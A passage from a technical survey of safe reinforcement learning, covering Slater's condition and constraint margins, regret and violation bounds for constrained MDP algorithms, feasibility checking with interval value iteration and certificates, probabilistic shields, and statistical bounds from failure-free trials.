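The best safe policy may use up the whole budget, so the surcharges can exclude it. Suppose the budget is 10, the best policy costs 10, and the surcharges add 3. The starting policy costs at most 9 with surcharges when the learner leaves it. A mixture with a share $y$ of the best policy then passes the test if $13y + 9(1-y) \le 10$, which gives $y = 1/4$. For a margin $m$ and an excess $e$, the share is at least $m/(m+2e)$. The learner doesn't have to toss a coin, because a single randomized policy has the same expected reward and cost as the mixture. Compared with the best policy, the mixture loses at most a fraction $2e/(m+2e)$ of the reward. For small $e$, this bound is about $2e/m$, which is inversely proportional to the margin.

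Regret is the total reward that the learner misses, compared with running the best safe policy in every episode. Leaving out logarithms, Liu and colleagues prove that it is at most on the order of

$$\frac{H^3}{m}\sqrt{|S|^3|A|K} + \frac{H^5|S|^3|A|}{\min\{m, m^2\}}.$$

The second term includes the loss during the initial phase, when the learner runs only the starting policy.

That phase can be extremely long. In the example, the surcharges must add up to less than 1 before the learner may leave the starting policy. With 25 states, 3 actions, 20 steps, $\delta = 0.05$ and 10 billion episodes, this takes about 4 billion episodes, even if the starting policy goes through the same states and actions every time. With a margin of 1 it takes about 16 billion, so the learner would still be running the starting policy after all 10 billion. Once the learner leaves the starting policy, any untried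 action carries a surcharge of more than 3,000, so the learner can try one in only about 1 of every 3,000 episodes. The theorem establishes that learning without violations is possible, but with these constants the algorithm is not practical even for a small problem.

Liu and colleagues also cover a learner that has a strictly safe policy but doesn't know its cost. The learner runs the policy until the estimated margin is at least three times the estimation error. In the example, this takes at most about 21,000 episodes, or 85,000 with a margin of 1, according to Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the error of an average. The formula in their appendix gives only about six episodes because it compares the error of an average cost per step with a margin for the whole episode.

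### OptPess-PrimalDual

A learner that can't name any safe policy can't guarantee a safe first episode. For this case, Liu and colleagues assume only that a strictly safe policy exists and that the learner knows its cost. Their second algorithm, OptPess-PrimalDual, accepts some violations and charges a price for cost. In episode $k$ it runs the policy that maximizes estimated reward minus the price times the estimated cost, and then updates a running total:

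$$\lambda_{k+1} = \max\{0,\ \lambda_k + \hat J_c(\pi_k) + \epsilon_k - d\}.$$

The multiplier on the cost is the running total of estimated violations, divided by a factor that grows like $m\sqrt{k}$. The learner measures each violation against the budget minus $\epsilon_k$. If the budget is 10, $\epsilon_k$ is 1 and the policy has an estimated cost of 12, the total rises by 3 instead of 2. The estimates are optimistic, so all the caution comes from $\epsilon_k$, which shrinks roughly like $1/\sqrt{k}$. The tightened problem may have no solution at first, but the learner can still find the best policy for any given multiplier by working backwards from the last step, without a linear programme.

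| | OptPess-LP | OptPess-PrimalDual |
|---|---|---|
| Known in advance | a strictly safe policy and its cost | the cost of some strictly safe policy |
| Source of caution | surcharges on estimated costs | a tightened budget |
| Choice of policy | linear programme | best policy at the current price |
| Violation, with probability $1-\delta$ | none in any episode | total bounded by a constant, however large $K$ is |
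| Leading term of regret | $\frac{H^3}{m}\sqrt{\lvert S\rvert^3\lvert A\rvert K}$ | the same |

The constant in the fourth row is large. In the example, $\epsilon_k$ falls to half the margin only after about nine trillion episodes, and the bound allows for a violation in each of them. The total is also a soft sum, so slack in some episodes can offset violations in others.

Stradi and colleagues' algorithm CV-OPS removes the need to know the cost and keeps total violation below a constant without any offsetting. It first searches for a strictly safe policy with two learners, one that minimizes violation and one that keeps picking the most violated constraint. The search stops once the accumulated slack clearly exceeds the estimation error. CV-OPS then starts S-OPS with a policy drawn at random from those it has tried. The proven bound on the search's length grows like $1/\rho^4$, where $\rho$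 is the largest margin that any policy achieves.

### What the margin does to the price

Methods that put a price on cost are called primal-dual methods, and they need the margin to limit that price. Let $\lambda^*$ be the price at which the best safe policy $\pi^*$ also maximizes reward minus the price times (cost minus budget). A strictly safe policy $\bar\pi$ with margin $m$ can't score higher at that price, so

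$$J_r(\pi^*) \ge J_r(\bar\pi) + \lambda^* m, \qquad \text{and therefore} \qquad \lambda^* \le \frac{J_r(\pi^*) - J_r(\bar\pi)}{m}.$$

If the total reward lies between 0 and 20, a margin of 2 limits the Lagrange multiplier to 10, and a margin of 0.1 limits it to 200. In the earlier example with reward $\sqrt{a}$, cost $a$ and a budget of zero, no finite multiplier was high enough because no action costs less than zero, so none is strictly safe. With a budget of 0.01, the action $a = 0$ has a margin of 0.01, the bound is $0.1/0.01 = 10$, and the correct multiplier is 5.

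Algorithms use the bound to limit their search for the Lagrange multiplier. *Provably Efficient Representation Learning for Low-Rank CMDPs* (2026) sets the highest multiplier to twice the bound. *Achieving Zero Constraint Violation for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Bai, Bedi and Aggarwal, 2022) also caps the multiplier at a value inversely proportional to the margin. A designer who overestimates the margin sets the cap too low. If one more unit of cost brings 5 units of reward and the multiplier can't rise above 3, the learner gains by exceeding the budget. A high cap also has a disadvantage, because the multiplier scales every error in the estimated cost. With a multiplier of 200, an error of 0.1 changes a policy's score by 20, as much as the entire reward of an episode.

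The margin also brings the Lagrange multiplier back down. When the multiplier is high, the learner chooses policies with costs below the budget, and the multiplier falls. *Constrained Online Convex Optimization without Slater's Condition* (Yu, Lee and Lee, 2026) replaces this effect with an extra term that lowers the multiplier directly. Its setting has no states, so the result doesn't automatically extend to MDPs.

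Published bounds depend on the margin $m$ to very different degrees. Kitamura, Kozuno and colleagues (2024) compare them in *A Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Algorithm for Constrained MDPs with Uniform PAC Guarantees*. Several regret bounds grow like $1/m$ and one like $1/m^2$. Their own algorithm has a $1/m$ regret bound, but its bound on the number of episodes with an error above a given size grows like $1/m^7$, so halving the margin multiplies that bound by 128. This high power may be due to the proof and not to the problem itself.

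When there are several constraints, a single policy must satisfy all of them with some margin. Suppose policy A has costs of 2 and 20 on two constraints, policy B has costs of 20 and 2, and both budgets are 10. Each policy is strictly safe for one constraint, but mixing them equally costs 11 on both. If A and B are the only options, no policy satisfies both constraints. *Primal-Dual Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* (2025) points out that an algorithm aiming for zero violation has to tighten the constraints without knowing how far it can go before no policy satisfies them. It therefore has to work out the margin first.

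### Zero violation from recorded data

An offline learner can't cause violations while it learns, but the policy it returns may exceed the budget. Chen, Zhang and Wen (2022), in *A Near-Optimal Primal-Dual Method for Off-Policy Learning in CMDP*, prove that without a strictly safe policy no algorithm can rule this out. For any algorithm and any number $N$ of recorded samples, they construct a problem where the expected violation is at least on the order of $1/\sqrt{N}$.

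In a small example, the budget is 10 and the learner has two actions. Either A costs exactly 10 and B costs 10.1, or the reverse. If the recorded costs are too noisy to tell the two cases apart, the learner will often choose the wrong action in at least one of them. More data can reveal a difference of 0.1, but a difference of 0.01 would then cause the same problem. Adding a third action that costs 8 solves this, because the learner can choose it some of the time and aim for an average cost of 9.8, leaving room for an error of 0.2.

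Tightening the budget reduces the reward. A policy that follows the best safe policy nine times in ten and otherwise takes the action with cost 8 has a cost of at most $0.9 \times 10 + 0.1 \times 8 = 9.8$ and loses at most a tenth of the achievable reward. In general, tightening the budget by $\kappa$ loses at most a fraction $\kappa/m$ of the reward, where $m$ is the margin. If the margin is only 0.2, the same tightening of 0.2 can lose all of it.

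Chen, Zhang and Wen use this method in an algorithm that, with high probability, returns a policy with zero violation. The number of samples it needs grows like $1/m^2$, and the designer has to know a lower bound on the margin $m$. They also require a strictly safe policy among those the data cover well enough. For example, if the data include no recordings of a robot standing still, the algorithm can't rely on standing still for its margin.

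### Lower bounds

Better algorithms can't remove the dependence on the margin. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs* (2022) studies a learner that can query a simulator in any state and must return a policy with zero violation. The number of queries it needs is on the order of

$$\frac{|S||A|}{(1-\gamma)^5\,\rho^2\,\varepsilon^2},$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $\varepsilon$ the acceptable loss of reward. The paper proves this as both an upper and a lower bound, leaving out logarithms, so halving the largest margin $\rho$ quadruples the number of queries. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* (2025) proves a lower bound for long-run average rewards with a family of problems that all have the same largest margin.

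If the final policy may exceed the budget by $\varepsilon$, the number of episodes needed does not depend on the margin, as in the first of the two episode counts that Liu proved in 2026. Liu's algorithm plans with a slightly larger budget, and every policy that meets the original budget is strictly safe under the larger one.

Stradi and colleagues prove a lower bound on regret during learning. They construct two problems, each with one state and one constraint. If an algorithm's total violation in one of them grows more slowly than $\sqrt{T}$ over $T$ episodes, then its regret in the other is at least on the order of $\sqrt{T}/\rho$.

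An algorithm that accepts a violation of order $\sqrt{T}$ can avoid this. *Beyond Slater's Condition in Online CMDPs with Stochastic and Adversarial Constraints* (2025) presents one whose regret and violation both grow like $\sqrt{T}$, even if no strictly safe policy exists. Its violation bound applies to the hard sum.

### Finding a larger margin while learning

The designer's starting policy may have a margin $m$ much smaller than $\rho$, the margin of the best policy available. *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (Zuo and Stradi, 2026) presents an algorithm, MA-OPS, that first uses the starting policy to search for a safer one while staying within the budget in every episode. After on the order of $1/(m\rho)$ episodes, it has a policy with a margin of at least $\rho/2$, and it mixes new policies with that one from then on.

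In the example with a budget of 10, suppose some policy has a cost of 3, so $\rho = 7$. After the search, the learner has a policy with a cost of at most 6.5, so it can run an untested policy in 26 percent of episodes instead of 17 percent.

The gain is much larger when the starting margin is tiny. With $m = 0.1$, $\rho = 5$ and a million episodes, the original analysis of S-OPS gives a regret on the order of $\sqrt{T}/m^2 = 100{,}000$. Zuo and Stradi improve this to $\sqrt{T}/m = 10{,}000$ for the same algorithm, using the fact that S-OPS rarely runs a policy whose cost is highly uncertain. MA-OPS achieves $\sqrt{T}/\rho + 1/(m\rho)$, which is about 200. These figures omit constants and the size of the problem. Zuo and Stradi also prove that no algorithm that is safe in every episode can improve on the MA-OPS rate by more than logarithmic factors. With MA-OPS, a small starting margin therefore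 slows the learner only at the beginning.

### Is the assumption mild?

Many papers call Slater's condition mild. *Provably Efficient Representation Learning for Low-Rank CMDPs* calls it "mild and widely adopted", and Zhou and colleagues call it mild in practice. Kitamura and colleagues justify this by saying that the condition holds when some strictly feasible policy exists, but that only restates the condition. The "do-nothing" policy that Stradi and colleagues mention gives a better justification, because a policy with zero cost has the entire budget as its margin.

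Doing nothing is not always harmless, as the earlier examples showed, and the argument fails completely when the budget is zero. Costs are never negative, so no policy can then have a cost strictly below the budget, as Slater's condition requires. Theorems that rely on this condition therefore cannot guarantee that the agent never enters an unsafe state. That guarantee requires the invariant sets and shields described in earlier sections.

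Even with a positive budget, Slater's condition only requires the margin to be greater than zero, while the bounds depend on its size. Suppose the cliff car's brakes fail one time in ten and going over the edge has a cost of 1. From $(3,3)$ the lowest possible risk is 0.271. With a budget of 0.3, Slater's condition holds, but no policy has a margin above 0.029, so a regret bound proportional to $1/m$ contains a factor of at least 34. A budget of 0.4 raises the largest margin to 0.129 and cuts the factor to about 8, but the designer has to accept up to 40 crashes in every 100 runs.

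## Checking the conditions when a model is available

A designer with a finite model of the environment can check before training whether any policy meets the safety requirement, though the right test depends on the requirement.

| Requirement | The model must contain | Computation | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| no failures | possible transitions, unsafe states, start state | backward algorithm | feasible exactly if the start state survives |
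| failure probability at most $p$ | the same, with transition probabilities | bounds on the lowest achievable failure probability | feasible if the upper bound is at most $p$, infeasible if the lower bound is above $p$ |
| expected cost at most $d$ | the same, with costs and the probability of each start state | lowest expected cost, by linear programming | feasible with a margin if below $d$, without one if equal to $d$, infeasible if above $d$ |

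### No failures

The backward algorithm is fast if the program keeps a count of each state's unblocked actions. When it deletes a state, it blocks every action that can lead there, and it deletes any state whose count falls to zero. This way, it handles each transition only once. A model with a million states, ten actions per state and ten possible next states per action has 100 million transitions, which a laptop can process in seconds. The run also finds the safe actions in each surviving state, which provide a shield and a safe starting policy.

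A program that rounds a probability of $10^{-20}$ down to zero may keep a state that it should delete. If the algorithm deletes the start state, every policy has some chance of failing, and the designer must decide what chance is acceptable.

### A limit on the failure probability

Let $\beta(s)$ be the lowest probability, over all policies, of ever reaching an unsafe state from $s$. It is 1 in unsafe states, and everywhere else

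$$\beta(s) = \min_a \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\beta(s').$$

The usual way to solve this is value iteration, which starts with an estimate of 0 for every safe state and repeatedly applies the right-hand side. After $n$ rounds the estimate is the lowest probability of failing within $n$ steps. This is correct for an episode of $n$ steps but too low for an agent that runs indefinitely, so an estimate below the limit doesn't prove that the true probability is below it.

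Suppose a state fails with probability 0.001 per step and otherwise stays put, whatever the agent does. It eventually fails with probability 1. After 100 rounds of value iteration, the estimated failure probability is $1 - 0.999^{100}$, or about 0.095, which is within a limit of 0.1. Programs often stop sooner, after the first round in which every estimate changes by less than a set tolerance. With a tolerance of 0.001, value iteration stops after two rounds with an estimate of about 0.002.

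The same error occurs with the cliff car whose brakes fail one time in ten. From $(3,3)$, the estimates after one, two and three rounds are 0, 0.19 and 0.271. Only the last is correct, so a designer who stopped after two rounds would accept a limit of 0.2 that no policy can meet.

This error also occurs in widely used model checkers, which are programs that compute such probabilities. In *Sound Value Iteration*, Quatmann and Katoen (2018) ran ordinary value iteration in two of them, PRISM and Storm, on a small model whose true answer was 0.75. With the tolerance set to one in a million, both returned 0.7248.

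### Bounds from both sides

Interval iteration solves the problem by running a second sequence of estimates that starts at 1 and falls:

1. Run the backward algorithm. Set $\beta$ to 0 in every surviving state and to 1 in every unsafe state, and keep those values fixed.
2. Give every other state a lower estimate of 0 and an upper estimate of 1.
3. In each round, apply the equation to both sets of estimates.
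4. Stop when the start state's upper estimate is at most $p$ (feasible) or its lower estimate is above $p$ (infeasible).

Without step 1, the upper estimate can stay above the true risk. For example, a parked car that stays parked has an upper estimate of 1 in the first round. Its next state is itself, so the estimate remains 1 forever, although the true risk is 0. Once the program has set the values of such states to zero, the equation for the lowest failure probability has only one solution, and both sequences converge to it.

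For the state that fails with probability 0.001 per step, the upper estimate stays at 1, so the test never accepts the limit of 0.1. The lower estimate exceeds 0.1 in round 106, which proves that the limit is infeasible. From $(3,3)$, the upper estimates are 1, 1 and 0.271, and the upper and lower estimates meet after three rounds.

Interval iteration can be slow. On the model with the true answer of 0.75, PRISM and Storm needed about 300,000 rounds. Quatmann and Katoen's sound value iteration gets more out of each round. For a fixed policy, let $f_k(s)$ be the probability of failing within $k$ steps, and $u_k(s)$ the probability that the outcome is still open after $k$ steps, meaning that the agent has neither failed nor reached a state from which it can't fail. Then

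$$\Pr_s(\text{failure}) \le f_k(s) + u_k(s)\,\max_{s'} \frac{f_k(s')}{1-u_k(s')},$$

where the maximum runs over the open states. The same formula with a minimum gives a lower bound. To see why, let $x$ be the highest failure probability of any open state, and $s^*$ a state that has it. A run from $s^*$ either fails within $k$ steps or is still open, and in the second case it fails with probability at most $x$. So $x \le f_k(s^*) + u_k(s^*)\,x$, which rearranges to $x \le f_k(s^*)/(1-u_k(s^*))$.

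In the example with 0.001, a single step gives $f_1 = 0.001$ and $u_1 = 0.999$. The fraction is 1, so both bounds equal 1 and the answer is exact. Quatmann and Katoen extend the method to MDPs, where the policy is not fixed, and report an average speed-up of about 20 percent on a large set of benchmarks.

*Optimistic Value Iteration* (2019) runs ordinary value iteration, guesses an upper bound slightly above the result, and then checks whether the guess is valid. If it isn't, the method has to try again, and difficult models can need many attempts. *The Revised Practitioner's Guide to MDP Model Checking Algorithms*, by Hartmanns, Junges and colleagues, compares the alternatives. Variants of value iteration can take exponential time in the worst case, while linear programming takes polynomial time. In the paper's experiments, however, value iteration, including the optimistic version, was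 a sensible default.

If the lowest failure probability is exactly $p$, the two bounds may keep approaching $p$ without ever showing whether the condition holds. Exact arithmetic with fractions can determine this, but it takes more computation.

### Answers that a second program can check

An upper bound is easy to verify once someone has found it. Suppose a program returns a number $x(s)$ between 0 and 1 for every state, with $x = 1$ in unsafe states, and

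$$\min_a \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,x(s') \le x(s)$$

in all the others. Then $x(s) \ge \beta(s)$ everywhere. Value iteration starts at zero, which is below $x$, and a round of it can't lift an estimate above $x$, so its limit $\beta$ is not above $x$ either. In the example with 0.001, the wrong answer of 0.095 fails the check, because $0.001 + 0.999 \times 0.095$ is about 0.096. Only $x = 1$ passes.

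The check also supplies a certified initial policy. In each state, some action satisfies the inequality, and an agent that starts in state $s$ and always takes such an action fails with probability at most $x(s)$. This policy therefore has a guaranteed margin of at least $p - x$ at the start state.

*Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs* (Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues, 2025) uses this inequality as a certificate. The reversed inequality is not enough to certify a lower bound, because it would accept $x = 1$ for a parked car, which satisfies $1 \le 1$ by staying put. The certificate for a lower bound therefore also includes a whole number for each state, 0 in unsafe states, such that every action has some chance of leading to a state with a smaller number. From a state with such a number, no policy is certain to avoid failure. A parked car has no such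 number, because staying parked never leads to a smaller one.

Rounding can make the check fail even when every number is a valid upper bound. If a program rounds 0.19 at $(1,2)$ up to 0.2 and leaves 0.271 at $(3,3)$, the check at $(3,3)$ fails, because $0.9 \times 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.28$, which is more than 0.271. Chatterjee and colleagues found that standard interval iteration with ordinary computer arithmetic produced many invalid certificates. Rounding each number in the safe direction, and moving only part of the way to the new value in each iteration, repaired many of them.

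Their two best methods together solved and certified 396 of 447 test models, with a limit of 15 minutes and 16 gigabytes of memory per run. Certificates for models with up to 100,000 states usually took less than a minute. The program usually ran out of time on models with more than ten million states. They proved their checking program correct with a proof assistant. They did not verify the step that turns a designer's description into the list of transitions, and a certificate cannot establish whether that description fits the real machine.

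### The probabilistic shield of 2025

The upper bound also makes it possible to shield an agent during learning when some risk is acceptable. The shield in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall, 2025) passes a risk budget from state to state, as the later shield for probability intervals does, but it assumes exact probabilities.

The designer first computes an upper bound $\beta$ that satisfies the inequality above and is at most $p$ at the start state. The agent's state is then a pair $(s,q)$, where $q$ is the remaining risk budget, or allowance, and it starts with $q = p$. At each step the agent chooses the probability $x_a$ of each action and an allowance $\alpha(s')$, no smaller than $\beta(s')$, for each possible next state. The shield accepts the choice if

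$$\sum_a x_a \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\alpha(s') \le q.$$

Suppose the cliff car with failing brakes starts at $(3,2)$ with a risk limit of 5 percent. If it brakes, the lowest achievable risk is 1.99 percent. If it keeps its speed, it moves to $(1,2)$, where the lowest achievable risk is 19 percent, so the shield does not let the agent choose this action with certainty. The agent may keep its speed with a probability of up to about 18 percent and brake otherwise, because $0.177 \times 0.19 + 0.823 \times 0.0199$ is 5 percent. Choosing that maximum probability uses up the 5 percent limit, so the agent must then take the least risky action everywhere.

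If the agent brakes for certain, it can save some of the allowance. The brakes fail one time in ten, and the car then ends up at $(1,2)$, where it needs an allowance of 19 percent. That uses 1.9 of the 5 percentage points. If the brakes work, the car arrives at $(2,1)$, where the remaining 3.1 points give it an allowance of 3.4 percent. Keeping the speed there leads to $(1,1)$, with a risk of 1 percent, so the shield now accepts it. At $(1,1)$, keeping the speed would carry a risk of 10 percent, so the agent may do that with a probability of at most about 27 percent and has to brake otherwise.

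The safety theorem covers every policy that chooses actions based on the current pair $(s,q)$, including those the agent tries while it learns. From any safe state with allowance $q$, the probability of failing within $n$ steps is at most $q$. This is true for $n = 0$. If it holds for $n$, the probability of failing within $n+1$ steps is at most the average of the next allowances, because unsafe states always have an allowance of 1. The shield keeps that average at or below $q$, so the bound holds for every $n$, and the probability of ever failing from the start is at most $p$.

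The agent also always has a permitted action, because in every state some action satisfies the inequality for $\beta$. An estimate from ordinary value iteration could break this guarantee. In the state that fails with probability 0.001 per step, with the wrong estimate of 0.095 and a limit of 0.1, the agent's allowance shrinks at each step to account for the risk it has just taken. At the sixth step, the allowance can no longer be at least 0.095. The shield then has no action to permit, although it should have rejected this state at the start.

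With the exact $\beta$, the best policy behind the shield is also the best of all policies that meet the limit. With an approximate $\beta$, its reward approaches that optimum as $\beta$ improves, provided Slater's condition holds, meaning that some policy has a failure probability strictly below $p$. The 2026 paper by Hamel-De le Court and colleagues puts a number on the loss. If the total reward lies between $-B$ and $B$ and $\beta$ is off by at most $e$, the loss is at most

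$$2B\,\frac{e}{e + p - \beta(s_{\text{start}})}.$$

An error of 0.001 causes a loss of at most 6.5 percent of $B$ when the margin is 0.03, but it may cause a loss of all of $B$ when the margin is 0.001.

The 2025 experiments used six simulated environments. In a 9 by 9 grid (81 states), the agent had to reach a coloured zone and avoid bombs, and a version with moving goals had 900 states. Two grids of 400 states had lava to cross or walk around. A media server with 462 states had to keep a buffer filled without overusing its fast connection. In a *Pac-Man* maze with one ghost, the model used for safety had more than 100,000 states. The limits on the failure probability ranged from 0.1 to 5 percent. The experiments used interval iteration to compute $\beta$ and trained the agent using PPO, a standard learning algorithm, with the shield in place.

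The shielded agent stayed within the limit throughout training in all six environments. In the four grid worlds with bombs or lava, it earned the maximum reward of 1, or almost that. It learned slightly more slowly than an unshielded agent, and much more slowly on the lava grids, where the unshielded agent walked straight across. Constrained Policy Optimization and a version of PPO that penalizes violations learned to stay within the limit, but neither earned a good reward in every environment. When the limit was relaxed to 50 percent, Constrained Policy Optimization solved two of the simpler environments, though far more slowly than the shielded agent.

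The comparison slightly favors the shield, which had the exact transition probabilities while the other methods had to learn from trials. It still shows that the calculation is feasible at this size. The paper's printed algorithm uses the maximum failure probability over all policies, but its definition uses the minimum. Implementing the algorithm as printed would make almost every start state appear unsafe under every policy.

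*Pac-Man* was manageable only because the safety model left out the coins, which affect the reward but not the danger. Each coin is either there or already eaten, so every coin doubles the number of states, and 34 of them multiply it by more than ten billion. Jansen and colleagues separated reward from danger in the same way in their experiments and report safety models at least ten orders of magnitude smaller than the full ones.

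### A cost budget

For a budget on expected cost, the test uses the flow constraints of the programme for a known constrained MDP, but with the cost as the quantity to minimize:

$$c_{\min} = \min_{q \ge 0} \sum_{s,a} q(s,a)\,c(s,a) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_a q(s',a) = \mu(s') + \gamma \sum_{s,a} P(s' \mid s,a)\,q(s,a) \text{ for every } s'.$$

Again, $q(s,a)$ is the expected discounted number of times the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$. If $c_{\min}$ is below the budget $d$, a strictly safe policy exists and the largest possible margin is $d - c_{\min}$. If $c_{\min}$ equals $d$, the requirement is feasible but Slater's condition fails. If $c_{\min}$ exceeds $d$, no policy meets the budget. The programme has one unknown for each state-action pair. For episodes of fixed length, *An Optimistic Algorithm for online CMDPS with Anytime Adversarial Constraints* (2025) uses separate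 unknowns for each step, so 25 states, 3 actions and 20 steps give 1,500 unknowns.

The solution also contains a starting policy. *Initial Distribution Sensitivity of Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2025) notes that this policy may do anything in states with no visits, since the agent never reaches them. That holds only for the start states in the model, so the policy may be meaningless if the robot starts somewhere else. The start probabilities $\mu$ can also determine whether the budget is feasible. In the earlier example, the budget is 25 and the best policy has a cost of 48 on ice and 0 on dry ground. The requirement is feasible if half of the episodes start on ice ($c_{\min} = 24$) and infeasible if 60 percent do ($c_{\min} = 28.8$).

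Solvers work with rounded numbers, so a reported minimum of 9.9999999 against a budget of 10 doesn't establish a margin. Rounding isn't a problem when the budget is zero and only unsafe states have a positive cost, because the backward algorithm can then determine whether some policy meets the budget without any arithmetic.

With several budgets $d_i$, the designer adds one unknown $z$, requires each expected cost to be at most $d_i - z$, and maximizes $z$. Zuo and Stradi write their search for a larger margin in this form. In the earlier example, one policy has costs of 2 and 20, the other has costs of 20 and 2, and the best mixture has two expected costs of 11. With budgets of 10, the largest $z$ is $-1$, so no mixture meets both budgets. Adding a third policy with two costs of 9 would raise the largest $z$ to 1.

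The probability of failure can be written as an expected cost. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Stochastic Stopping Time*, Mazumdar, Wisniewski and Bujorianu (2024) end the episode when the agent reaches a goal or an unsafe state, and set the cost of each action to the probability that it leads directly to an unsafe state. The expected total cost, without discounting, is then exactly the probability of failure. For example, when the cliff car brakes at $(1,1)$, the first step has cost 0. The car moves to $(0,1)$ with probability 0.1, and braking there has cost 0.1, so the expected total is 0.01. A linear programme can therefore maximize reward while keeping the probability of failure at or below a limit $p$. Mazumdar and colleagues assume that every policy ends the episode within a known number of steps, which excludes a car that can stay parked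 forever short of its goal.

### One policy against a whole set of models

When the transition probabilities are known only as intervals, the designer can still compute the worst-case risk of a given policy. For each action, the program first gives every possible next state its lowest probability. It then adds the remaining probability to the most dangerous state up to its upper limit, then to the next most dangerous, and so on until none is left. Suppose an emergency stop ends in a clean halt (probability 0.7 to 0.9, no further risk), a skid (0.1 to 0.2, risk 0.2) or a spin (0 to 0.1, certain failure). The lowest probabilities add up to 0.8. Of the remaining 0.2, 0.1 goes to the spin and 0.1 to the skid, so the worst-case risk is $0.2 \times 0.2 + 0.1 \times 1 = 0.14$. Interval iteration with this step in every round gives the worst-case risk for the whole run.

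A policy that fails this test may still be safe. Braking from $(3,2)$ has a risk of 2 percent if the brakes fail 10 percent of the time, and 6.4 percent if they fail 18 percent of the time. After 100 brake tests with 10 failures, both rates are plausible, so the designer can't certify that braking meets a 5 percent limit. More tests may make that possible.

To search for a safe policy instead of checking one, the program chooses the action in each state that does best under the worst-case probabilities. The 2026 shield computes its upper bound this way. Storm supports interval models of this kind, and *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026) gives a tutorial in Python. If data keep arriving, the designer can repeat the computation. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* lists when to do so as an open challenge.

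For expected costs, Zuo and Stradi use a linear programme to find the worst case over a set of models. The worst-case total must come from a single model. Suppose the agent ends up in either the left or the right corridor, each with a probability between 0.4 and 0.6, and both cost 10. The expected cost is 10 in every model. A cruder bound that takes the highest probability for each corridor separately gives 12, and using it would wrongly rule out the policy under a budget of 11.

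### Continuous systems

Computing the maximal controlled invariant set exactly is practical only up to about six continuous dimensions. Checking a particular controller is much easier. Reachability analysis computes, step by step, a region that contains every state the system can be in. Suppose that under some controller, each step moves the system from position $x$ to $0.5x + w$, with noise $w$ between $-1$ and $1$, and the system starts between $-1$ and $1$. After one step it is within 1.5 of zero, and after two it is within 1.75. From any position within 2 of zero, the next position is also within 2, so the system never leaves that range. If the unsafe region begins at 5, the controller is safe.

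*Scalable Synthesis of Verified Controllers in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Xiong and Jagannathan, 2021) applies this idea to systems with more than 800 dimensions. A grid with only two cells per dimension would have $2^{800}$ cells, whereas computing the reachable region of a linear system under a linear controller takes only matrix multiplications. The program generates many linear controllers and searches for a schedule that switches between them every few steps and keeps the reachable region out of the unsafe one. It abandons schedules that are already worse than the best one found, and it stops early if a later region lies inside an earlier one, because the system can then never leave the regions already computed.

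The verified schedule shields a neural network that pursues the actual task and needs no verification itself. Before each action, the program computes the region where the system could be one step later. If that region lies inside the verified region, or inside the set of allowed start states, the network's action goes ahead. Otherwise the linear controller acts.

The guarantee requires linear dynamics, noise with a known maximum, and, unless the early stop applies, a fixed number of steps. Xiong and Jagannathan suggest approximating a nonlinear system by a linear one and treating the approximation error as noise, but this requires a bound on that error. A failed search is inconclusive, because a controller outside the program's list might be safe.

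Barrier certificates avoid the step-by-step computation. A barrier certificate is a function $h$ of the state that is at most zero at the start, positive in every unsafe state, and unable to rise from zero to a positive value under the controller. Suppose a car at a continuous distance $d$ from an edge, moving toward it at speed $v$, brakes by one unit of speed per second, and let $h = v^2/2 - d$. Beyond the edge, $d$ is negative, so $h$ is positive. While the car brakes, $v^2/2$ and $d$ both fall at the rate $v$, so $h$ stays constant. A car that starts with $d \ge v^2/2$ therefore stops in time, and this short calculation covers infinitely many states. If the brakes are 20 percent weaker than assumed, $h$ rises during braking and the proof fails. The function $v^2/1.6 - d$ works instead, but it requires 25 percent more distance.

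For random systems, the function only has to be at least 1 in unsafe states and not rise on average. Its starting value is then an upper bound on the failure probability, by the same argument as for the certificates of Chatterjee and colleagues. With brakes that fail one time in ten, a car at speed 1 that always brakes has $h = 0.1^{d+1}$, and $h = 0$ once it has stopped. The average after one step is $0.9 \times 0 + 0.1 \times 0.1^{d}$, which equals the value before the step. The same formula works for a road of any length. Such a function is hard to find for a complicated system, and failing to find one does not show that the system is unsafe.

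Verifying a neural controller directly requires bounding its outputs over whole regions of states, and the errors in these bounds can grow quickly. Suppose the next position is $x + u$ and the network computes $u = -x$, which brings the system to zero in one step. A program that uses only the fact that $x$ and $u$ both lie between $-1$ and $1$ will bound the next position between $-2$ and $2$. These bounds double at every step, reaching $-1{,}024$ and $1{,}024$ after ten. Better tools track how $u$ depends on $x$, but Xiong and Jagannathan note that the error still grows with the number of dimensions and that the network's structure adds to the computation, so these methods have trouble with large systems.

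## Checking the conditions from trials and data

Without a trusted model, a designer can find out how safe a policy is only by running it, simulating it or studying data recorded from other policies.

### Trials without a failure

If a policy fails with probability $p$ in each run, it gets through $n$ independent runs without a failure with probability $(1-p)^n$. When $p$ is above $1 - 0.05^{1/n}$, that probability is below 5 percent. After $n$ clean runs the designer can therefore state with 95 percent confidence that

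$$p \le 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

If no trial fails, the 95 percent upper bound on the failure probability is 13.9 percent after 20 trials and 5.8 percent after 50, according to *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning. Lowering the bound to 1 percent takes 299 trials without a failure, and lowering it to 0.1 percent takes 2,995. If a trial fails, the designer can use the Clopper–Pearson bound, which is the largest failure probability that would still give a 5 percent chance of seeing so few failures. With one failure, a bound of 1 percent takes 473 trials. *CORE-RL* (2026), a method for certifying policies without looking inside them, uses this bound because the common approximations are unreliable when failures are rare.

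Trials without failures give little information about an expected cost that comes mostly from a rare event. Suppose again that a fall costs a robot vacuum 1,000 and the budget is 25 per round. After 100 rounds without a fall, the average cost is zero, but a fall rate of 2.9 percent is still plausible, and that rate would make the expected cost 29 per round, which is over the budget.

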